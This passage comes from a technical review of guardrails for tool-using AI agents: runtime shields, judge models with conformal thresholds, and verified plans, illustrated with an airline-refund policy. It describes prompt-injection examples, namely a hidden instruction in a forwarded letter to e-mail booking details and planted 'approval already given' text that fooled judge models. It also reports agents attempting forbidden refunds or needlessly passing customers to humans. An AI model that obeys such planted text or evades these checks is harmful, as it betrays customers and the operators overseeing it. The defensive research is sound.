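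In the second stage, a model writes the guard code and revises it until it passes a set of generated tests or runs out of attempts. The researchers then ran 61 tests of their own. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% of them on average when the model started from a human-made list of passages, and 75% when the whole process was automatic. For the worst tool, the pass rate was 54%.

The success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5% with the automatic guards on the 22 tau-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Because all 22 tasks include a forbidden request, this result shows little about how many permitted requests the guards would block.

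### False assurance

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that drafted rules satisfy a set of safety assertions before using them. It reduces every situation to a fixed list of facts, each with a limited set of values, and a language model drafts rules about these facts. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for a combination of values in which the rules allow something that a safety assertion forbids.

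Suppose the model drafts "allow any refund that the customer has confirmed", and the airline has asserted that no refund may exceed the payment. The solver would return a counterexample in which the rule allows a confirmed refund larger than the payment. The model revises the rule and the solver searches again. When the solver finds no counterexample, the assertion holds for every combination of values. Human administrators review the rules before release.

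The proof covers only the assertions someone wrote. If nobody wrote one for the daily cap, the rules can pass every check and still fail to enforce R3. At run time, a language model also supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted text, so a correct rule may give the wrong result because a fact is false. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov reduced attacks by instructions hidden in tool results on two benchmarks. This is evidence of security against such attacks, but not that a model can translate a company's policy faithfully.

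Dantas and colleagues use the term "false assurance" for a clean result that rests on a wrong specification. A proof that the agent obeys the specification doesn't show that the specification matches what the airline meant. If the policy caps refunds at $1,000 but the specification sets the cap at $10,000, a verifier can prove that the agent complies with the specification even when it pays out $9,000.

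Other checks on the formal text have the same limit. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. A program then checks the syntax, the names and whether the rules contradict each other, and the $10,000 cap would pass all three checks.

A complete check would have to show that the policy and the specification agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets out this criterion and concludes that nobody can check it directly, because the policy is written in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. For example, Yu and colleagues' figure for the unprotected airline agent is 66.3% or 36.8%, depending on how one reads the confirmation clause. The higher figure assumes that each change needs its own "yes",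 and the lower one assumes that one "yes" covers everything the agent has just listed.

### Checking the translation

The usual recommendation is for a person to compare the rules with the policy clause by clause, and NOMOS helps by storing the original sentence beside each rule. But a reviewer who goes through the rules one at a time will miss any clause that has no rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore adds a check that each requirement in the policy has at least one rule representing it.

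Another method translates each formal rule back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the method caught 26 of 31 translation errors. In the five it missed, the rule lacked a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. A human reviewer could easily overlook these errors too.

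Concrete examples are easier to judge than formal rules. Zwerdling and colleagues have the model write cases of compliance and violation for each clause, such as a customer who cancels an insured economy ticket and one who tries to cancel an uninsured one. Someone who knows the policy but can't read code can check each case. Without that review, a mistake can go unnoticed, because a model that misreads a clause may write examples with the same mistake. The fully automatic guards, which the model had revised against its own tests, still failed a quarter of the researchers' tests.

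*ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore recommends scenarios from independent authors, along with mutation tests. In a mutation test, the engineer deliberately breaks a rule, for example by raising the cap, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that part of the rule.

Replaying past conversations can expose some errors in the rules without anybody writing tests. A telephone company's policy in tau2-bench requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues replayed it over recorded conversations and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay is good at finding rules that block too much, but it can't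 reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule blocks nothing.

An independent human translation of a policy can contain the same error as the compiled rules. The airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a compiled rule that blocks the flight-changing tool for all basic economy bookings. Another clause lets these passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but upgrades use the same tool, so the rule blocks them too. The researchers' hand-written rules had the same fault. In a replay, the hand-written rules gave the same result for all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, so the comparison couldn't reveal the error. A language model that reviewed a sample of refusals against the full policy flagged three blocked upgrades as mistakes, and the transcripts confirmed that they were.

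### Rules that need a judge

Review cannot turn R4 into an exact rule. A program can compare the recipient's address with a list and find card numbers by their pattern. But "the passenger in 14C needs a wheelchair after her hip operation" contains no name or card number and still reveals something private about an identifiable person. The shield needs a judge for such cases, usually a language model that reads the message and scores how likely it is to break the rule.

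Code should still handle every check it can do exactly. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code checks everything it can verify from the tool records. A judge model answers only questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the action. The judge's "no" counts only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

An audit by Yu and colleagues suggests why this division makes sense. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 calls, and its verdict differed from their rule-based checker's on 77. In 30 of those, the transcript showed that the model had made a factual error. For example, it four times classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about how to read the confirmation clause.

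*Think Before You Act* also had to correct for a judge that reported violations too often. It dropped 17 airline questions on which the judge confidently reported violations in more than 10% of a tool's development calls. It also switched off a check on transfers to human staff because the check flagged 26% of transfers in otherwise successful conversations. These changes make the agent more usable, but any policy clause that depended on a dropped question loses that check. After two rejections, the system lets the agent's next attempt through unchecked, so it isn't a sound shield in Ray's sense.

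### Misses and false blocks

The airline has to choose the score at which the shield blocks a message. A low threshold catches more violations but blocks more permitted messages. Suppose a judge gives only three scores, distributed like this:

| Score | Share of forbidden messages | Share of permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 1% |
| Medium | 8% | 9% |
| Low | 2% | 90% |

If the shield blocks only high-scoring messages, it misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted messages. If it also blocks medium-scoring messages, it misses 2% of violations and wrongly blocks 10% of permitted messages. If it blocks high-scoring messages and a random half of medium-scoring ones, the rates are 6% and 5.5%, respectively.

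Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no wrapper that uses only these scores can get misses down to 2% with fewer than 10% false blocks. The best rule first blocks messages with the score that is most common among forbidden messages relative to permitted ones, then those with the next highest ratio, until it reaches the miss rate that the airline tolerates. The theorem assumes that blocking a message doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but it often does.

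To do better, the shield needs more information or a judge that makes better use of the information it has. Ray tested the second possibility with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same actions and text, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output and nobody had authorised it. A judge with 3 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in 56% of pairs, barely better than chance, while a judge with 7 billion did so in 97%.

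Even a good judge will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the airline's agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 break R4. The judge catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else:

- violations blocked: 95% of 100 = 95
- permitted calls blocked: 2% of 99,900 = 1,998
- all blocks: 95 + 1,998 = 2,093, of which 4.5% are right

An employee who reviewed every block would see about 21 false alarms for each real violation, and might well start approving them without reading them. Applying an exact rule before the judge can greatly reduce the false alarms. R4 concerns only unapproved recipients, so the shield can check the address first. If 2,000 of the calls go to such recipients, including all 100 violations, the same error rates produce 95 correct blocks and 38 false ones, so 71% of blocks are correct. But the judge may be less accurate on this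 narrower group, so the airline would have to measure the judge's error rates again.

### What a conformal certificate promises

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting the threshold so that the miss rate has a guaranteed limit. The airline collects n messages that people have confirmed as violations and has the judge score them. It sets the threshold at the lowest score and blocks every message that scores at or above it. A new violation gets through only if it scores lower than all n examples. The chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1) if the new violation is the same sort of case as the old ones, so that each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score lowest.

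With 19 examples, the limit is 5%. With 99 examples, the airline can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and keep the same limit, since 5/100 is 5%. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples and future violations, so a particular threshold may do worse. It holds however poor the judge is, because a poor judge results in a threshold that blocks more, so the guarantee doesn't limit false blocks.

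With fewer than 19 example violations, the only way to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% is to block everything. In Ray's experiment, 23 judges scored 132 short instructions, of which 35 were violations. Each calibration used only half of the violations, at most 18, so at a 5% target every judge blocked everything. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. The instructions came without the context of a real tool call, so a judge might do better in actual use.

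If one call in 1,000 is a violation, the airline's staff would have to read about 19,000 calls to find the 19 examples they need. To limit the risk to 5% across a whole run of ten calls, the simplest method allows each call a tenth of that, or 0.5%, which requires at least 199 examples. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs avoids having to divide the risk between calls.

The guarantee also fails if someone writes messages to deceive the judge, because these don't resemble the examples. Ray added a short text to the violations claiming that an administrator had already given approval. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. The airline could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it knew the largest increase any such text could cause. Testing attacks gives only a lower bound on that increase, because an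 untested text could raise the miss rate further.

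## Checking a plan before the first action

A shield checks one call at a time. In constrained planning, the agent must first write a plan in a form that a program can check, and it may act only on a plan that meets the specification. This lets the airline check the whole plan before the agent changes anything in the booking system.

Developers have tried three ways to check an agent's plan before its first action. A program can verify the finished plan and send it back if it breaks a rule. A program can also restrict what the model writes as it writes, so that a forbidden call never reaches the tool. Or the system can commit to a plan based only on the customer's request, before the agent reads any text that a stranger may have tampered with.

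### A plan as a graph

Soteria is the most complete system for verifying finished plans. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SOTERIA* on two customer-service benchmarks and one for office and computer tasks. In a one-time setup, a language model drafts a specification from the policy and the tools' definitions, and people correct it. For each request, a planner model writes a plan in a small programming language, an automatic prover checks it, and an executor model carries it out.

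The plan is a graph of states and transitions. Each state is a stage in the procedure, and each transition leads to another state and performs at most one action, such as a tool call. When several transitions leave a state, each has a guard, which is a yes-or-no condition on the data collected so far. The agent may take a transition only if its guard is met. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is done, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue.

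He and colleagues' example is a request to cancel a booking. The policy says that the agent must first verify that the passenger hasn't flown, and that the customer may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The planner writes this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | look up the booking | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if 24 hours or less, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
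| DO_CANCEL | cancel the booking | DONE |

The plan looks sensible and would give most customers the right answer, but it never checks the flown status.

Writing plans this way also helps with R2, the rule that a refund may not exceed the recorded payment. The $420 payment is unknown until the lookup, but the plan can define the refund as "the amount paid in the booking found at LOOKUP", and a prover can show that this is within the limit whatever the amount is. If the plan instead refunds the sum that the customer mentions, the proof fails unless a guard first compares that sum with the recorded payment.

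Some steps, such as choosing a suitable flight from a list, can't be written as code. The plan can give such a step to a language model and attach a condition to the answer, for example that the chosen flight has enough seats. The prover assumes the condition holds, and Soteria tests it during the run. If the model keeps giving answers that fail the test, the run halts.

### Contracts and the three checks

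The prover has to check a plan without running its tools, so each tool needs a contract. The contract states what must be true of the tool's arguments (the precondition) and what will then be true of its result (the postcondition). For `refund`, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the destination is valid, and the postcondition that the tool returns a payment number.

The prover works through the graph from the first state and collects all known facts about the plan's variables. Each tool call adds that tool's postcondition, and each branch adds its guard. Soteria uses the facts collected at state s, written Σ(s), for three checks, which it passes to Dafny, an existing program verifier.

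The first concerns contracts. For every call, what the prover knows must imply the tool's precondition P:

Σ(s) and guard ⇒ P(arguments)

Next, the prover checks that the plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ or g₂ or … or gₙ

The cancellation plan passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the guards had been "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have matched neither.

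The policy check looks at complete paths. For each tool that a rule mentions, the prover keeps a log of the calls along the path, with their order, arguments and results. It also records which tools' results went into each variable. At every final state, accepting or halting, all the rules must hold over these logs. The rule about flown flights becomes:

for every call c to `cancel_booking`, there is a call c′ to `check_flown` such that c′ comes before c, concerns the same booking and returned "not flown"

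This rule is slightly stricter than the airline's R1, which requires the check but doesn't specify what its result must be. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no flown checks, so no c′ exists and the path violates the rule. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation. The prover rejects a plan if any path violates the rule, so it rejects this one.

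The planner receives a diagnosis that identifies the broken rule, revises the plan and submits it again. The revised plan must call `check_flown` and branch on the result. If it cancelled regardless of the result, there would still be a path on which it cancels after the passenger has flown.

A rule about where a value comes from can still allow a wrong value. In an example from He and colleagues, a refund amount must derive from the booking record. The prover checks that the lookup's result went into the amount, so a refund of twice the payment would pass. To stop an $840 refund on a $420 booking, the airline would also have to state R2 as an inequality.

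Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The prover checks each sub-plan separately and gives it a contract, so the planner can use it like a tool. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partially verified plan and warns the executor about the rules it couldn't prove.

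### From the plan to the run

In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the executor receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking is 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. But the executor is a language model and may still call any tool, so a proof about the plan doesn't guarantee anything about the run.

Soteria therefore adds a runtime shield. For each proposed call, the shield tests the tool's precondition, provisionally adds the call to the trace and checks the trace against the rules. If the executor tries to cancel without checking whether the flight has been flown, the shield blocks the call and returns a message to check first. A shield could send the same message without a plan, but Soteria's executor also has the plan's remaining steps.

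A strict mode permits only the calls that the plan allows in its current state. Suppose a customer asks to cancel one booking and see the details of another. If the agent tries to look up the second booking just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan doesn't contain it. Guided mode allows it because a lookup breaks no rule. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the separate shield.

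### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models. They used the airline and shop from tau2-bench and 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and terminals. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three guardrails, including AgentSpec, a rule-based runtime monitor. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the models, the results were:

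| | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, unguarded | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Safe success, unguarded | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Safe success, best baseline | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Safe success, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task, unguarded | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while no baseline avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks.

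The zero shows only that the shield worked, because the researchers counted violations using the same rules that the shield enforces. The agent could still have broken any part of the policy that those rules don't capture. For instance, the airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. In the formulas He and colleagues list, one requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed and another requires the amount to be $100 or $50 per passenger, but none ties the amount to whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would pass. The 24 airline rules also don't include the customer's confirmation.

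The researchers also didn't finalise the rules before the tests. Formalising each benchmark's policy took a few hours, and they corrected some wrong specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. These changes were sensible maintenance, but they mean the figures don't show how a first translation would have performed on new tasks.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 8 of 43 tasks with Soteria and 13 without it. Opus still had more safe successes with Soteria, because more than half of its completions without the tool broke a rule. The most common breach was writing a file without reading anything before or after, which is careless but often harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer of these tasks with Soteria (9.3%, down from 16.3%).

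The gains for customer service are much larger, and the proof explains only part of them. In the shop, the unguarded Opus agent made the change the customer needed in only 57% of the tasks that required one. It often collected all the information and then passed the customer to a human. With a plan that said which change to make and when, it always made one. He and colleagues' ablation, in which they added one component at a time on the airline tasks, separates the effects more clearly:

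| | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without any check | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + plan check | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + runtime shield | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plans removed only three violations for each model, and the shield removed the rest. The experiments didn't include an unverified plan with the shield, so the table can't show how much verification adds to the shield. It may add little on these tasks, because nearly every rule requires something to happen before a call, which a shield can enforce.

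The main results also come from one attempt per task. A repeat on the airline tasks used five runs, GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Soteria's safe success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. With that model and retry limit, planning reduced violations of these rules but did not clearly improve the safe success rate.

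Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan whenever the customer replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost four times as much as without a guardrail. With Opus, planning added a median of 2.7 seconds to each turn, and occasionally about 8 seconds. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent because the executor wasted fewer steps.

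### Making sure the confirmation follows

Plan checks have a clearer advantage with R5, which requires a confirmation message after every refund. A shield that checks single calls can't enforce this rule, but a plan check can detect that the message is missing before the refund happens.

Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every path through the graph ends. "Eventually" then means "before the end of this path", which the prover can check. If a path issues a refund and reaches DONE without sending a message, the plan fails, like the one without a flown check. It also fails if the path leads to a halting state after the refund, so the planner can't avoid sending the message by giving up.

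This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem that no sound and transparent shield can enforce R5, because the proof covers only runs that follow the plan to the end. If the system crashes after the refund goes out but before the agent sends the message, the customer isn't told about a refund that can't be reversed. Soteria's final check of the trace will find the missing message if the executor ends the task early, but after a crash even that check may not run. The airline would need a separate process that looks for unconfirmed refunds and sends the messages.

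The experiments provide little evidence of how well this works in practice. Of the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote for the three benchmarks, only two require a later action. Both are in Toolathlon and require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it.

### Plans in ordinary language

Soteria's planner has to write in a formal language. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for people who would rather plan a dinner or a week's appointments in their own words. In one scenario, a counsellor must escort a family to another room one person at a time without leaving certain relatives alone together.

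GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts the rules from the user's request. It translates the rules into temporal logic and then back into English so that the user can confirm or correct each one. Once the plan has also been translated, a model checker, a program that examines every state the plan can reach, looks for violations. If it finds any, GPT-4 has at most three attempts to revise the plan before the user has to step in.

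Each rule has a slider for strictness. Breaking a hard rule invalidates the plan, while breaking a soft one only produces a warning. The lower the slider, the less likely the checker is to test the rule at all. A soft rule is useful for a tennis lesson that the user would move to fit in a meeting. An airline could hardly use one for its refund limit (R2), because the checker would sometimes skip it.

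Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its various parts. They rated the full system significantly higher than plain GPT-4 for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. They were rating plans that no agent carried out, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many violations the checker prevented. The study is therefore better evidence that letting users review the rules is valuable than that the resulting plans are safe.

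A plan in ordinary language creates a second translation problem, because the formal version may not match what the planner wrote. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using a simplified set of planning puzzles. GPT-5 translated each plan and its goal for a model checker, which decided whether the plan was valid. The verdict was right for 95.9% of the translations the checker could read. If the 6.9% it couldn't read count as errors, the figure falls to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time.

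On easy puzzles, formal checking made a strong model less accurate. The model checker's reasoning is exact, so the extra errors come from translating the plan into formal language. Ramani and colleagues also found formal versions that passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Formal checking may still be worth using where somebody needs a proof that others can inspect, but only if the formal version matches the plan. Soteria largely avoids this problem because its planner writes directly in the prover's input language, and the executor receives the same plan.

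### Restricting what the model can write

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is producing a tool call and does not use a written plan. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, selecting each one from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. If its first selection leads to a forbidden call, it can go back and select a different token.

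The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument is of the right type. Agent-C then adds the completed call to the trace and uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the specification. If none could, it discards the call and the model tries again. Commercial providers don't release their models' full probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to get another call. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-8B, retrying during generation solved 42.1% of the shop tasks, while prompting again solved 36.5% and used far more tokens.

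The rules can refer to the order of calls and to the current contents of the database. In one shop task, a customer wanted a refund paid to her PayPal account, although she had bought the goods with a credit card. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still tried to pay the PayPal account. Agent-C looked up the order's payment method and rejected the call, and the agent then passed the customer to a human.

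Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench, and every run with it complied with their rules. Sonnet 4.5's safe success rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained more on the retail tasks, rising from 25.5% to 53.3%, but on the airline tasks it did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent do something harmful. The Sonnet agent took the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without protection and in none with Agent-C.

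Some of Soteria's improvement on the shop tasks may come from a baseline that performed unusually badly. Unguarded Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 46.5% of the tasks in He and colleagues' tests, while Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, succeeded on 76.5% without protection in Kamath and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, different rules and different simulated customers, and He and colleagues set the models to a low reasoning effort.

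Agent-C gives the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record the customer's approval in the trace. A rule can then require that record before a refund. But the model itself triggers the tool call, so if it treats "maybe" as "yes", the trace still satisfies the rule.

For R5, checking output as the model writes it is weaker than checking a plan. Z3 allows the refund because the agent could still send the confirmation next. If the model tries to finish without sending the confirmation, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The operator learns that something is missing, but only after the refund has been paid.

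### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

The rules so far restrict what the agent may do, whatever its reasons. An agent can also go wrong when someone hides an instruction in text it reads. Suppose the customer forwards a doctor's letter with her refund request, and the letter contains a hidden instruction to e-mail her booking details to a stranger. If the planner reads the letter before writing the plan, it may include that e-mail as a step.

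In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as the date of an illness from a letter, but it can't call tools. Because the program's steps are already fixed, an instruction in the letter can't add another step, such as sending an e-mail.

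The letter could still change a value. If the program takes the refund amount from the letter, whoever wrote it controls the amount. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this against a policy before each tool call. The airline could refuse any payment whose amount or destination comes from an attachment. Soteria's rule that a refund must derive from the booking record is similar, but it checks only that the booking record contributed, so a wrong source may have contributed too.

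CaMeL has two limits for an airline. First, it trusts the user's request, but the airline's user is the customer, who may ask for $600 on a $420 booking. CaMeL protects her from strangers, but the airline still needs rules such as R2 to protect itself from her. Second, a fixed program can't handle a task whose steps depend on text the agent has yet to read. If the customer asks the agent to do whatever her travel agent's letter requests, nobody can write the plan without reading the letter.

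### When the world changes or a tool misbehaves

A plan check relies on facts that may have changed by the time the agent acts. In a real booking system, for example, other users can change the data in the meantime. The benchmarks don't test this, because their airline and shop databases change only when the agent calls a tool.

Suppose the agent checks a booking at 9:00 and finds that the passenger hasn't flown. She boards at 9:20 and confirms the cancellation at 9:30. The trace already contains a flown check for the right booking with the answer the rule requires, so Soteria's shield would allow the cancellation. Soteria writes a new plan after each message, and according to He and colleagues, the prover starts each plan with empty logs, so the 9:30 plan would have to include a fresh check. But the executor can skip that step, and the shield would still accept the 9:00 result.

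A stricter airline rule would require the check to be the last call before the cancellation. Agent-C's language can't express "immediately before", although Kamath and colleagues say they could add it. An Agent-C rule can instead read the database when the model proposes the call. The data may still change between the reading and the action, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process alters it.

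That assumption fails when one customer opens two chats. Say she has already received $700 today, the cap is $1,000, and she asks for $200 in each chat. Both agents read $700, both conclude that $900 is within the cap, and together they bring her total to $1,100. More careful planning by either agent can't prevent this, so the refund tool itself has to check the total and pay in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

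A tool may also break its contract. If `cancel_booking` returns a booking whose status isn't "cancelled", Soteria aborts the run, because the proofs that relied on the contract no longer hold. Stopping is reasonable, but it leaves the customer with a partly executed plan. If the faulty tool is `refund`, the money may already have gone out, but the customer won't get the confirmation included in the plan. If a tool returns "cancelled" without cancelling anything, the result matches the contract and Soteria can't detect the failure.

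An ordinary network timeout can also cause a double refund. In strict mode, when a call fails because of the network, Soteria reports the error to the model and lets it try again. But the bank may have paid the refund before the connection dropped, in which case the second attempt would pay the customer twice. The trace would show only one refund, because Soteria records a call only after its result comes back. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment system ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

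## Checking tool calls and their arguments at run time

A runtime shield can allow or block a tool call based on the values in it, such as the amount and destination of a refund, as well as the tool's name. A rule that checks these values is called an argument filter.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

The simplest way to limit an agent is to list the tools it may use. Suppose a customer paid $420 for booking B17 by credit card, and the airline sends refunds only to the original payment method. The agent might propose any of these calls:

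| Call | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| `refund(B17, $420, original card)` | allow |
| `refund(B17, $600, original card)` | block, because the amount exceeds the payment |
| `refund(B17, $420, a different card)` | block, because the money would go to the wrong place |

A list of permitted tools treats all three calls alike. If `refund` is on the list, the agent can refund $600 on a $420 booking, and if it isn't, the agent can't refund anybody.

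In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a household robot that can use the same "pour" action to water a houseplant or, unsafely, to pour water on a laptop. In another example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who may be her son or a new colleague with the same name.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about such cases. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a check, which is a list of conditions, and an enforcement, which is what happens if all the conditions hold. In the rule for Bob, the trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. R2, the airline's limit on refunds, would look like this:

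```
rule @refund_limit
trigger refund
check amount_above_payment
enforce stop
end
```

The rule is short because most of the logic is in `amount_above_payment`, an ordinary function that somebody has to program. That function is reliable only if it uses the right amount and the right payment.

### One refund call, step by step

Suppose the customer says she paid $600, and the model believes her. A careful shield would handle the resulting call as follows:

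| Step | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Intercept | The shield holds the call before the tool runs. |
| Parse | It checks that the tool exists and that the call has a booking number, an amount and a destination. |
| Standardise | It turns "$600.00" into 60,000 cents and "b17" into B17. |
| Fetch facts | It reads the payment from the booking record: 42,000 cents. |
| Evaluate | It compares the two amounts, and R2 fails. |
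| Decide | It blocks the call. |
| Log | It records the call, the facts, the failed rule and the decision. |

Two recent systems carry out most of these steps. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for agents that scans the text inside each call for signs of an attack. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each call against formal rules and the current contents of the database. This second system is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

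AEGIS intercepts tool calls by patching the software libraries that connect an agent to its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library sends the call to a separate server and suspends the agent until the server responds. Setup takes two lines of code, and AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks. But it can't stop a call that bypasses the patched libraries, so it meets Anderson's "every time" requirement only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools.

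A check has to parse nested lists in the arguments, because an attacker can hide a command below the level that a simple check reads. AEGIS extracts text from up to 32 levels of nesting.

The shield should standardise arguments before checking them, because a program may treat "600" and "$600.00" as different values. It should then pass the standardised version to the tool, so that the tool acts on the same value the shield checked. Small mistakes in standardising cause false blocks. In LeanGuard's tests, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls were stopped because of a fault in how the system handled price precision.

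The facts a shield checks must come from a source the model can't influence. If the shield accepted the agent's statement that the customer had paid $600, the rule would allow a $600 refund whatever the customer had actually paid. LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the database for each call and derives the facts from that. It never treats text in a tool's result as evidence, so a planted note claiming the customer has already approved the refund has no effect on the check.

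LeanGuard treats the customer's confirmation as a fact of the same kind. Each confirmation applies to one action with specific arguments, and the agent can use it only once. If the customer confirms a refund of $420, the agent can't use that confirmation to refund $600 or to make a second payment. The confirmation also expires if the relevant database records change before the agent uses it. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the customer confirms on a trusted screen. In their experiments, another model call simulated that screen and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. The proof of LeanGuard's correctness doesn't cover the step that turns the conversation into a confirmation record.

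To evaluate a call, LeanGuard combines three types of rule. A permit makes a kind of action possible at all, a requirement must hold whenever it applies, and a forbid rules an action out. In words, the formula is:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no forbid applies, and no part of the check produced an error

For example, a permit rule might let the service agent issue a refund if the customer owns the booking and the amount is no more than the payment, while a forbid rule blocks refunds for bookings under investigation for fraud. A call without a permit fails automatically, so the agent can't use a new tool until somebody writes a permit for it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision always matches the formal meaning of its rules.

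LeanGuard records an allowed call before the tool runs, whereas Soteria records it after the result comes back. Recording the call first prevents the double refund that can follow a network timeout. If the bank's response is lost, the refund stays on record as possibly paid, and the system doesn't retry it automatically, so someone has to check whether the money went out. The early record can also enforce the daily cap (R3) across two chats, provided they share one record and the shield handles one call at a time. The first $200 refund raises the customer's total from $700 to $900 before the bank pays, so the shield adds the second refund to $900 and blocks it.

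AEGIS signs each log entry and includes in it a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This lets an auditor trust the record of who approved a bad refund, though it doesn't prevent the refund.

### What to do with a call that breaks a rule

The shield can simply refuse the call. In LeanGuard's tests, agents that learned only that a call had not run often tried it again. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions.

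A refusal works better when it includes a reason. When LeanGuard returned the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm", the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models tested, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that an agent later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is low partly because many of these actions should never run. An attacker can also learn from the reason which condition to meet, but this helps little if the attacker can't alter the records the shield relies on for its facts.

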